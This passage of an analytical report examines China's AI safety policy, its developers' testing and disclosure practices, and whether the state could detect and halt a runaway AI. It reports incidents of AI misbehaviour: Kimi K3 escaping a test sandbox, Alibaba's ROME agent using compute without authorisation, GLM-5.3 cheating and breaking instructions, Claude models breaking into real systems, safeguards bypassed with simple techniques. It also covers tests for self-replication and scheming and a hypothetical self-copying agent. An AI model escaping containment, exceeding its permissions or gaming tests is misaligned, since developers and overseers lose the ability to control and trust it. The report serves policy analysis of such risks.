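These scientists have some access to the government. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led a report for the World Internet Conference, an annual meeting that the CAC organises. They proposed that governments agree on emergency procedures for catastrophic AI risks, including suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models from use. But AI Safety in China points out that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. A regulator may give experts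 a platform simply to gather ideas or gain prestige.

Some of the warnings that Chinese scientists sign are also about misuse rather than runaway AI. Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the Tsinghua dean, joined Western researchers in London in April 2026 and signed a statement about AI-driven attacks. Its signatories warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could have some of the hacking abilities of states, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Governments may find it easier to cooperate on misuse because neither side has to admit that it could lose control of its own models.

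### Concern, diplomacy or one regulator's view

MIRI takes the Chinese statements as signs that Beijing wants to cooperate on the danger. It selected them to support that conclusion, and it has an interest in the conclusion because the international agreement it wants would need China. Several of the statements are too vague to be strong evidence. For example, Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global governance framework with broad consensus could apply to almost any AI policy.

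Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They wrote in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice, but that the technical detail of version 2.0 might mean Beijing's mostly symbolic talk about risk was becoming serious. They also saw a self-interested reason for the party to worry, since an AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too, and the party works hard to prevent any independent power from arising in China.

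A more suspicious explanation is that China talks about the danger to slow down its American rivals. China has fewer chips and slightly weaker models, so it would gain from a pause that held its rivals back more. TC260 publishes the framework in English as well as Chinese, and in version 3.0 it promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as a place to agree on global rules.

The timing of the releases counts against this explanation. TC260 launched versions 2.0 and 3.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event. In 2025 China could have presented version 2.0 at the UN General Assembly a week later, but it used that occasion to promote AI adoption in other countries' economies. Chinese state media also attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development, which a government trying to slow Anthropic would be unlikely to do. Diplomacy probably explains some of the speeches to foreign audiences, but it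 doesn't explain a long technical document that standards bodies are turning into Chinese standards.

The warnings might also reflect mainly the views of the CAC and the experts around it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. That gives it a reason to identify new risks in each September's update. CAICT, which answers to a different ministry, put loss of control well down its list.

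This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Experts from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, and in 2026 the subject was taken up by Xi and Qiushi, neither of which speaks for the CAC. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also jointly issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Senior officials most likely now accept that the danger is real and want someone to deal with it, but rank it below economic growth and political stability.

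Precautions that hurt China's own interests would be better evidence of Beijing's views than another speech. Kimi K3's escape in the British test gave regulators an obvious occasion to act. Ordering Moonshot to delay its next model until it had fixed the problem would make a leading Chinese company lose money and time, and would be hard to explain as diplomacy. Letting foreign inspectors test unreleased Chinese models would be even stronger evidence, because it would expose Chinese secrets. If China instead asked for limits that applied only to the largest computing clusters, nearly all of which are American, the suspicious explanation would become more plausible.

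Legislation would show whether the concern extends beyond the CAC. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of certain high-risk AI technologies. The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs such a law yet, according to AI Safety in China. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A law that covers only content, data and industrial support would suggest that officials still address loss of control mainly in speeches. The warnings will have had a practical result if the law includes a power like Zhou's and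 gives an agency the staff to use it.

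## How Chinese developers test and contain their models

The leading Chinese developers publish much less about the dangers of their models than leading American developers do. In June 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had not published a frontier safety policy, the document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Research institutes in China and testers abroad have published more on the serious dangers of Chinese models than the companies that built them have. Z.ai began to act differently in August, with mixed results. Outsiders know very little about how much these companies test privately.

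A developer's precautions affect two of the four conditions for loss of control. Testing may show that a system misbehaves, and monitoring gives the developer its first chance to respond in time.

### What a careful developer does

Before releasing a model, a careful developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could do serious harm. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives many examples. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe how much its Opus 4.7 model could help with known weapons. It also tested versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model is capable of. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated computer networks, and British and American government testers ran their own hacking tests.

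A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer will act on such results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve developers with a published policy and found that these policies typically cover thresholds of capability and risk, safeguards, commitments to pause, and who decides. OpenAI, for instance, rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking under its own policy, but not at the level called Critical, because the model could not by itself produce complete attacks on well-defended real systems.

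A careful developer also monitors the models its own staff use. Employees often work with a new model before the public can, and may give it access to the company's code and machines. This monitoring is probably the most important precaution against loss of control, because a model can escape before it is released. Finally, the developer publishes what it tested and found, so that outsiders can check its reasoning.

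The leading American developers don't do everything on this list. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after broad use inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

### How the companies rate

Seven experts graded the companies for the index, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The panel included Stuart Russell, of the University of California at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who has warned the UN about human extinction. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

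| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety policy | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
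| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Nationality explains only part of this ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Elon Musk's xAI, and the French developer Mistral came last. The three leading companies, all American, scored far higher than nearly all the others.

The F grades for risk assessment reflect how little the Chinese companies had published about their newest models. The institute found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or hacking dangers in what DeepSeek had released about V4 or Alibaba about Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai did a little better, indicating that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety tests, but it gave no details of those tests. It also reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software, but it presented the score as evidence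 of the model's skill and drew no conclusion about risk.

DeepSeek knows about the risks despite its silence. Thorbecke reported that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent company paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy".

The institute did not rate Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent, so there is less evidence about them. Most of what is known about Moonshot comes from Kimi K3, whose hacking results are missing and whose safeguards are weak. ByteDance and Tencent are even harder to judge, but their absence from the index is not evidence against them.

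### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not immediately let everyone download it. At first only trusted partners could use it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

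The safeguards did poorly in an outside test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, has accused it of copying Claude, and designed the comparison. But the lowest success rate was 64%, so the safeguards would look weak even if bias had inflated the results considerably.

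Another outside test bears more directly on loss of control. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and, in a separate evaluation, that it violated instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. Cheating on a test is far from escaping human control, but a careful developer would want to find this tendency before release. Z.ai's delay, however, was mainly about misuse by hackers.

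In November Concordia AI and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which advises developers of powerful open-weight models to sort their models into three zones. A developer could freely release a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

Tse and colleagues advise developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights after further training, as well as how the released version behaves. Once weights are public, the developer's only remaining protection is safety training, which further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo. They therefore want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

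They deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. That is a reasonable description of the evidence, but the omission is odd given what else they say. They point out that nobody can recall open weights once they are released, that harmless-looking further training can erode a model's safety, and that a flaw such as an ability to fool monitors could spread to every product built on the model. All of these would make a runaway system harder to stop. Their red lines, borrowed from another framework, do cover loss of control, so a model that crossed one would still be in the red zone.

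The document also doesn't commit Z.ai to anything. It contains recommendations to developers in general, with no thresholds for Z.ai's next model, no named person who could block a release and no test results. It is still the closest thing to a safety policy that any of the three rated Chinese companies has put its name to.

### What is documented and what is only presumed

The Future of Life Institute warns against assuming that a company has skipped a safety precaution whenever it has published nothing about it, because companies control what they disclose and outsiders often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

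| Practice | Documented difference | Only presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Five American companies had published one by June 2026; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not | That the Chinese companies have no internal rules |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The American leaders publish methods and results; the three Chinese companies published almost nothing on their flagship models | That they ran no such tests |
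| Safeguards | GLM-5.3's failed far more often than Claude's in Anthropic's test | That other Chinese models are equally weak |
| Monitoring inside the company | The American leaders have published more about theirs | That Chinese companies do not watch the agents their staff use |
| Channels for worried employees | Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblower policies; the three Chinese companies have not | That Chinese employees who raise concerns get ignored |

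Chinese companies' internal safety practices, as far as they are known, are better than the companies' grades might suggest. The institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with some precautions for models used internally and some ability to respond to incidents. Alibaba has safety staff in the team that builds its Qwen models and in its wider security department, and it has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' misaligned tendencies. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did the Western companies xAI and Mistral.

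Laws explain some of the difference in what Chinese and American developers publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a frontier model. China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers such risks. Chinese companies also tend to wait for official standards, while American companies write voluntary commitments, so the lack of published pledges may partly reflect how business and government deal with each other in China.

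This defence is limited, because filing documents privately with a regulator can't reassure anyone abroad, and if no rule covers runaway agents, the filings may not mention them either. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek defer to government guidance, which the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The companies may have good private practices, but they have given outsiders little evidence of them.

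### Tests by Chinese research institutes

China does have people who test for loss of control. Most of the published work comes from institutes that don't sell the leading models.

The most relevant Chinese developer is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the lab's July 2025 tests of recent frontier models for seven dangers. The tests used two kinds of limit, yellow lines that serve as early warnings and red lines that mark unacceptable outcomes.

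| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No model crossed the red line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No model crossed the red line |
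| Collusion between AI systems | No model crossed the red line |

In 2025, only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, set off warnings for copying themselves and for deception. A system would need both abilities to escape control. Few frontier models were reasoning models then, but most are now, so the result may apply to the typical frontier model.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update from February, concentrated on five of the dangers and left out collusion and biological and chemical weapons. The researchers made the hacking scenarios more complex and tested whether one model could persuade another. They also studied what they call "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behavior gets worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. This is worth studying because a developer could test an agent thoroughly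 before release and still miss a fault that develops later. The researchers also proposed and tested countermeasures.

Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has developed its own frontier-risk tests, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). So at least two Chinese institutes work on the dangers that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, said Chinese tests tend to neglect.

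CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for misuse and published the results in November 2025. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to bypass their safeguards. CAICT is a state-affiliated think tank, so its decision to publish unflattering results about three of China's best-known developers is some evidence against the idea that Chinese institutions only test foreign models or hide bad news.

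In late 2025, researchers from the Shanghai laboratory and two other institutions tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tasks. The models managed some simple attacks, but none got past real defences, and the researchers reached the more reassuring conclusion that current models were not yet a significant threat. That conclusion now looks outdated, because Kimi K3 has since completed an entire simulated network attack by itself, although nobody was defending the network.

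*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026, assesses the readiness of 24 countries rather than the behaviour of models. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the work, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax among others. The report's risk analysis draws on evaluations by other people, incident statistics and expert opinion. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what deployed AI systems may do, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

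Qiao and colleagues recommend that developers of systems that could do severe, irreversible harm test them before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut them down. These are the main elements of a frontier safety policy, and the company policies the report cites as examples are from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A report with this many Chinese contributors would have been a natural place to mention a leading Chinese company's policy if one had been published by then. The omission is weak evidence that the gap found in June had not closed by November.

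This work shows that China has the expertise to run serious tests, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot would hold back a model because of a test result from Shanghai.

### Kimi K3 and ROME

Two incidents with Chinese systems stand out. In the better known, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped in August 2026 from a testing environment that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed. Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* says the American firm Frontier Security reported that the model had bypassed the environment's isolation and reached information outside it. Moonshot did not immediately comment. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes the escape to a flaw in the environment's setup and records no harm.

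By the definitions used here, this was a deviation, a minor failure that people could easily contain. It is stronger evidence about the model than about Moonshot, because the barrier that failed was not Moonshot's. Frontier Security warned that other models with strong reasoning could probably find the same shortcut.

ROME is a more telling case for judging a developer, because this agent got round its own developers' limits on machines they were responsible for. Researchers linked to Alibaba were training it when it used computing resources without authorisation, and they disclosed the episode themselves. The Future of Life Institute doesn't name ROME, but it lists an Alibaba incident of "agentic behaviors without permission" that is probably the same one. Its reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with the incident properly.

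The American incidents of 2026 were more numerous and more serious than the two Chinese cases, neither of which has a publicly known outside victim. They include OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the misaligned activity that the company has reported to other organisations. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

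### Why the American list is longer

American companies might have more incidents because their models are more capable, because they disclose more, or because they are more careless.

The American models' greater capability probably explains much of the difference in severity. A model has to be good at hacking before a configuration error can lead to a break-in at another company, and the American models were months ahead. If this is right, and Chinese models match the American models of spring 2026 by mid-2027, as expected, serious Chinese incidents should start to appear by then. If none do, other factors also contributed to the difference.

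Outsiders depend more on developers to disclose small incidents than large ones. A company can easily keep quiet about an agent that misuses its own training machines, so there may be many unreported cases like ROME in both countries. A break-in at another company is harder to hide because the victim can disclose it. Hugging Face published its own account of the July intrusion, and a Western victim of a Chinese agent would have good reason to do the same. A victim inside China might be less willing or less free to do so. Because the leading Chinese models are open-weight, outsiders can also discover bad behaviour without the developer's help, as Frontier Security did with Kimi K3.

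Comparing the number of disclosed incidents can be very misleading. Suppose American companies run nine times as many agents as Chinese companies, in line with Parrack's estimate of what their chips allow, and disclose 60% of their incidents while Chinese companies disclose 20%. (The disclosure rates are invented.) If the agents misbehaved equally often in both countries, American companies would still disclose 9 × 3 = 27 times as many incidents.

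Carelessness played a part in the American incidents. Anthropic's connection error was a basic mistake for a company testing models that can hack. Similar accidents at several companies within a few months suggest that the industry's test environments were not ready for its models. The high grades in the index are compatible with this, since a company can write an excellent safety policy and still misconfigure a network.

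But the longer list of known American break-ins doesn't show that Chinese companies are more careful. Most of those break-ins began during tests of what the models could do, and a company that runs no hacking tests can't have an accident during one. Instead, the company or somebody else finds out what its model can do after release. The American list is longer partly because American companies ran these tests, which is good practice, but ran them badly.

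Capability, the number of agents and the amount of testing seem enough to explain most of the difference, and disclosure a good part of the rest. There is no good evidence that American companies contain their models worse than Chinese companies would contain equally capable ones. Whether Chinese developers avoid the same accidents will depend partly on simple precautions, such as checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet before putting a strong model in it.

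## Whether the Chinese state could notice and stop a dangerous system

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, but none of its national rules explicitly requires developers to test whether a model could escape control. The state could probably stop a dangerous system quickly once national leaders knew about it. It is much less certain that they would find out in time, because the strictest rules apply only when a company offers a model to the public.

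### From the laboratory to public release

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that is good at hacking and tends to hide its mistakes. At first only its staff use the model, as an agent that writes code and runs experiments. The CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not apply yet, because they cover only services offered to the public in China.

Newer rules on ethics review do apply. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies told companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees to review AI projects before they start, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. According to the introduction to CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management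 Services*, the committees must confirm that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the party-led social order. A determined committee could stop a project before it starts. But the company either appoints the committee or hires an outside centre, and in April the standards institutes had only just announced plans to define how reviewers should assess risk.

The company then decides to sell access to the model. Under the Interim Measures, it must register any model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the model must pass a security assessment first. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the company prepares documents on its training data, data labelling and plans for monitoring the model in use, then tests the model for 31 risks listed in a national standard. The standard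 is formally a recommendation, but companies have to meet it in practice to register, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics.

The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for these tests and update it every month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of risks. The sample questions, which are sold as a supplement to the standard, include some that test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The other risks concern discrimination, unfair business practices, individual rights and reliability. The imaginary model could pass all of these tests and still hide its mistakes and break into networks.

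TC260, the standards committee, told developers in a February 2024 draft to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. None of these is among the 31 risks.

Still, the content rules show that the state can change how companies build models. In 2025, the China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Regulators who can enforce these rules could probably also enforce a test for self-copying, if they wanted one.

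Open-weight models are harder for the Chinese state to control. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists exemptions for open-source AI among the main features of Chinese regulation. An order to withdraw a model also can't remove copies already downloaded abroad.

### When something goes wrong in use

China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to addressing loss of control directly. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. However, Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the text as high-level opinions that prepare for later regulation, so inspectors have little to enforce. Xinhua's *China unveils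 guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) shows that the guidelines are also part of a campaign to spread AI through the economy.

If an agent breaks into another company's network, the victim or the developer has to report it as a cybersecurity incident. China tightened its reporting rules in November 2025, and operators now have only hours to report a serious incident. If an agent deceived its developers without damaging a network or leaking data, that would probably not count as an incident.

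The government's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and advise companies on what to do before, during and after each. The guidelines are not binding, and AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. It also found no new duties for AI developers in the revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025. Legislators amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) gives no details of the changes.

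Finally, officials may order the company to switch the model off. The Interim Measures let them suspend a public service that seriously breaks the rules. No published rule gives a particular agency the power to halt a model that a company uses only internally.

| Stage | Rule or guidance | Binding? | Covers models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a project starts | Ethics review measures, 2026 | Yes, on trial | Yes |
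| Before public release | Interim Measures, 2023 | Yes | No |
| Tests for registration | National standard with 31 risks, 2025 | In practice | No |
| Agents in use | Agent guidelines, 2026 | Mostly advice | Unclear |
| Reporting an incident | Cybersecurity reporting rules, 2025 | Yes | Only if a network or data suffers |
| Emergency response | TC260 guidelines, 2025 | No | No, they address public services |
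| Order to suspend | Interim Measures, 2023 | Yes | No |

China has had one real trial of this system with an AI agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. AI Safety in China reports that the industry ministry warned about certain versions through its vulnerability database on 5 February. About five weeks later, central regulators restricted OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents in real time and shut them down as soon as they found a risk.

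Five weeks is quick for a bureaucracy, but OpenClaw's faults were easy to notice because anyone could download it and see what it did, and no powerful Chinese company had a reason to hide them. Regulators would find it much harder to notice a dangerous model that a company had not released.

### Adding safety policies to the emergency system

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill the gap with rules China already has. Under the Emergency Response Law, officials handle disasters in four phases. They try to prevent and prepare for an emergency, watch for early signs, contain the harm, and then rebuild and learn from what happened. A frontier safety policy would fit into the first two phases. Before a model became dangerous, its developer would define several levels of ability above the model's current one and commit to precautions for each. During development and use, it would regularly test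 whether the model had reached one of those levels.

The government could enforce this through registration. A company would file its safety policy with its other documents, and the model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks as well as the existing 31. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, so China wouldn't need to design new ones. In the response phase, companies would cut off access to a dangerous model, and data centres would shut down the hardware it needed to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without punishing the people who reported them.

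Voluntary promises have worked poorly, which supports making the policies compulsory. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories.

The proposal would still leave regulators dependent on the companies. Zhang and colleagues concede that such policies work only against dangers that somebody has anticipated and can measure, and that companies which audit themselves may report too little. A company could also use a model internally for months before it applied for registration, so regulators would need to require tests before internal use and have a way to check that the company had done them.

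Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" would deal with a later stage by giving the State Council the power to suspend high-risk AI work. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou wants strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse, and describes the existing rules as fragmented, weakly implemented and unclear about authority. Chinese leaders can already halt a company without a special law, so the main benefit of the proposal would be that officials would know in advance who could give the order and on what evidence.

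### The slow progress of an AI law

A national AI law would be the obvious place for such a power, but China still has none (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026), and the government has not published a draft. The State Council listed a draft in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025 (Geopolitechs, *China's AI law*, 2025). In May 2026 it promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026), and the state planning agency repeated the promise on 3 November.

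Chinese lawyers also disagree about what the law should contain. In April a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. Two articles in state media that month argued that conditions were not ripe, or that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

Testing rules could arrive sooner. On 29 June a State Council meeting called for better systems of testing and certification. In *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), Trivium China took this as a sign that Beijing was preparing to decide which models companies may release. The meeting also called for faster construction of very large computing clusters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). If the new tests cover only the content that models produce, they will do little about loss of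 control.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Someone would also have to run the tests. The most obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, and it uses Tsinghua's telephone number and address.

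UK AISI is a government body whose technical staff test leading models, sometimes before release. As of mid-2025, CnAISDA did no testing of its own and had no clear official mandate, although its leaders credibly said the government supported it. Some of its members test models, but they answer to different institutions, and companies have no known duty to show them unreleased models.

The British institute is limited too, because it can't legally block a release and depends on companies' goodwill for early access. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in China and the United States, where the people able to test models often lack authority and the people with authority lack expertise. China could fix this faster than most countries by giving one of CnAISDA's members the power to demand access to models, but so far its priorities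 seem to be elsewhere. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a July conference in Shanghai, describes regulators still concentrating on content and laboratories treating safety as a compliance matter.

### The argument that a one-party state is more dangerous

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made the best-known case against China in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. They compared the danger of an AI accident to Chernobyl and argued that Beijing has often played down technological hazards and then mismanaged the resulting crises.

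A Chinese official whose career depends on superiors has a reason to hide a problem from them in the hope of fixing it first. In a democracy, a newspaper, a court or an opposition politician may expose the problem anyway, but in China the Communist Party controls all of these. Officials also have political targets to meet, and someone who delays a prestigious project over an uncertain danger may get blamed for the delay and get no credit for preventing a disaster.

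China's response to SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, fits this description. The first cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. On 3 April 2003 the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one hospital in the city had 60. On 20 April the party dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and officials raised the city's count from 37 to 339. After that the government moved very fast, and workers built a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week. The outbreak was over by July.

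After SARS, China built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to national health officials, to prevent local officials from hiding the next outbreak. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials held back reports anyway, and national officials learned of the outbreak after internal notices leaked online. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. In January 2020, Wuhan reported no new cases for days while the province held its annual political meetings. On January 23, the government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

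COVID-19 is the more worrying case for AI, because China already had a good reporting system and people didn't use it. A system for reporting AI incidents could fail for the same reason if companies had to report through city governments that had invested in them.

At Chernobyl, secrecy helped cause the accident and delayed the response. Soviet specialists knew by 1983 that lowering the control rods, which normally slows the nuclear reaction, could briefly speed it up in that type of reactor, but they did not properly explain this to the operators. On 26 April 1986, at the end of a badly run test, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went down and the reactor exploded. The government announced the accident almost three days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation.

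Democracies also have accidents of this kind. A Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster partly on collusion between the operator, the regulator and the government. The American company Boeing left a flight-control program out of the pilots' manuals for its 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. But in both cases, journalists, courts and legislators exposed much of what had gone wrong.

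The picture caption in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about safety pressure on the AI industry, mentions OpenAI and Anthropic employees who reportedly fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Outsiders rarely hear such fears from inside Chinese companies. Chinese employees may worry less because their models are weaker, but they also have fewer people they can safely tell.

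### The argument that the party would stop it

The opposing argument is that the party is so intent on control that it does not tolerate independent newspapers, and is unlikely to tolerate an AI system that acts independently. It can also halt companies without waiting for a court. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's public share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the CAC had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from Chinese app stores within days of its New York listing, and later that month the government banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects.

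These examples show that the state has the power to intervene, but they are weaker evidence of its judgement. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, attributes the Ant decision to leaders' alarm after the company's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation, and uses it as an example of regulators serving political interests. Leaders might treat a dangerous AI project much more gently than they treated Ma if they considered it a national triumph.

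Civil aviation is better evidence, because the purpose there was safety. China had one of the world's worst records in the early 1990s. A crash near Xi'an in 1994 killed 160 people. The regulator then adopted rules modelled on American ones and invited American regulators and Boeing to help train its people. In 2007, worried that the industry was growing too fast to stay safe, it stopped accepting applications for new airlines for several years. Chinese airlines had no fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022, while traffic grew greatly. After a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model two days before the United States did.

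So a one-party state can put caution ahead of growth for years. But aviation had unusual advantages. Officials can hardly hide an airliner crash, passengers can refuse to fly, and China needed foreign regulators' trust to fly abroad and sell aircraft. Openness had limits even in aviation. Three years after a China Eastern crash killed 132 people in 2022, investigators had still not published a final report.

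Aviation differs from the epidemics mostly in whether officials could hide the failure and whether they gained by hiding it. An AI agent that copies itself inside a company's own data centre resembles the early epidemic more than the crash. A break-in at a foreign company would be more like the crash, because the victim could announce it.

### Software that copies itself

Runaway software, like an epidemic, can spread while officials hesitate, and it may spread far faster. As a hypothetical example, if an agent and each of its copies made one more copy every six hours, there would be 16 copies after a day and 4,096 after three days, about as long as the Soviet government took to announce Chernobyl. At that rate, the five weeks between the first OpenClaw warning and the restrictions would be far too long.

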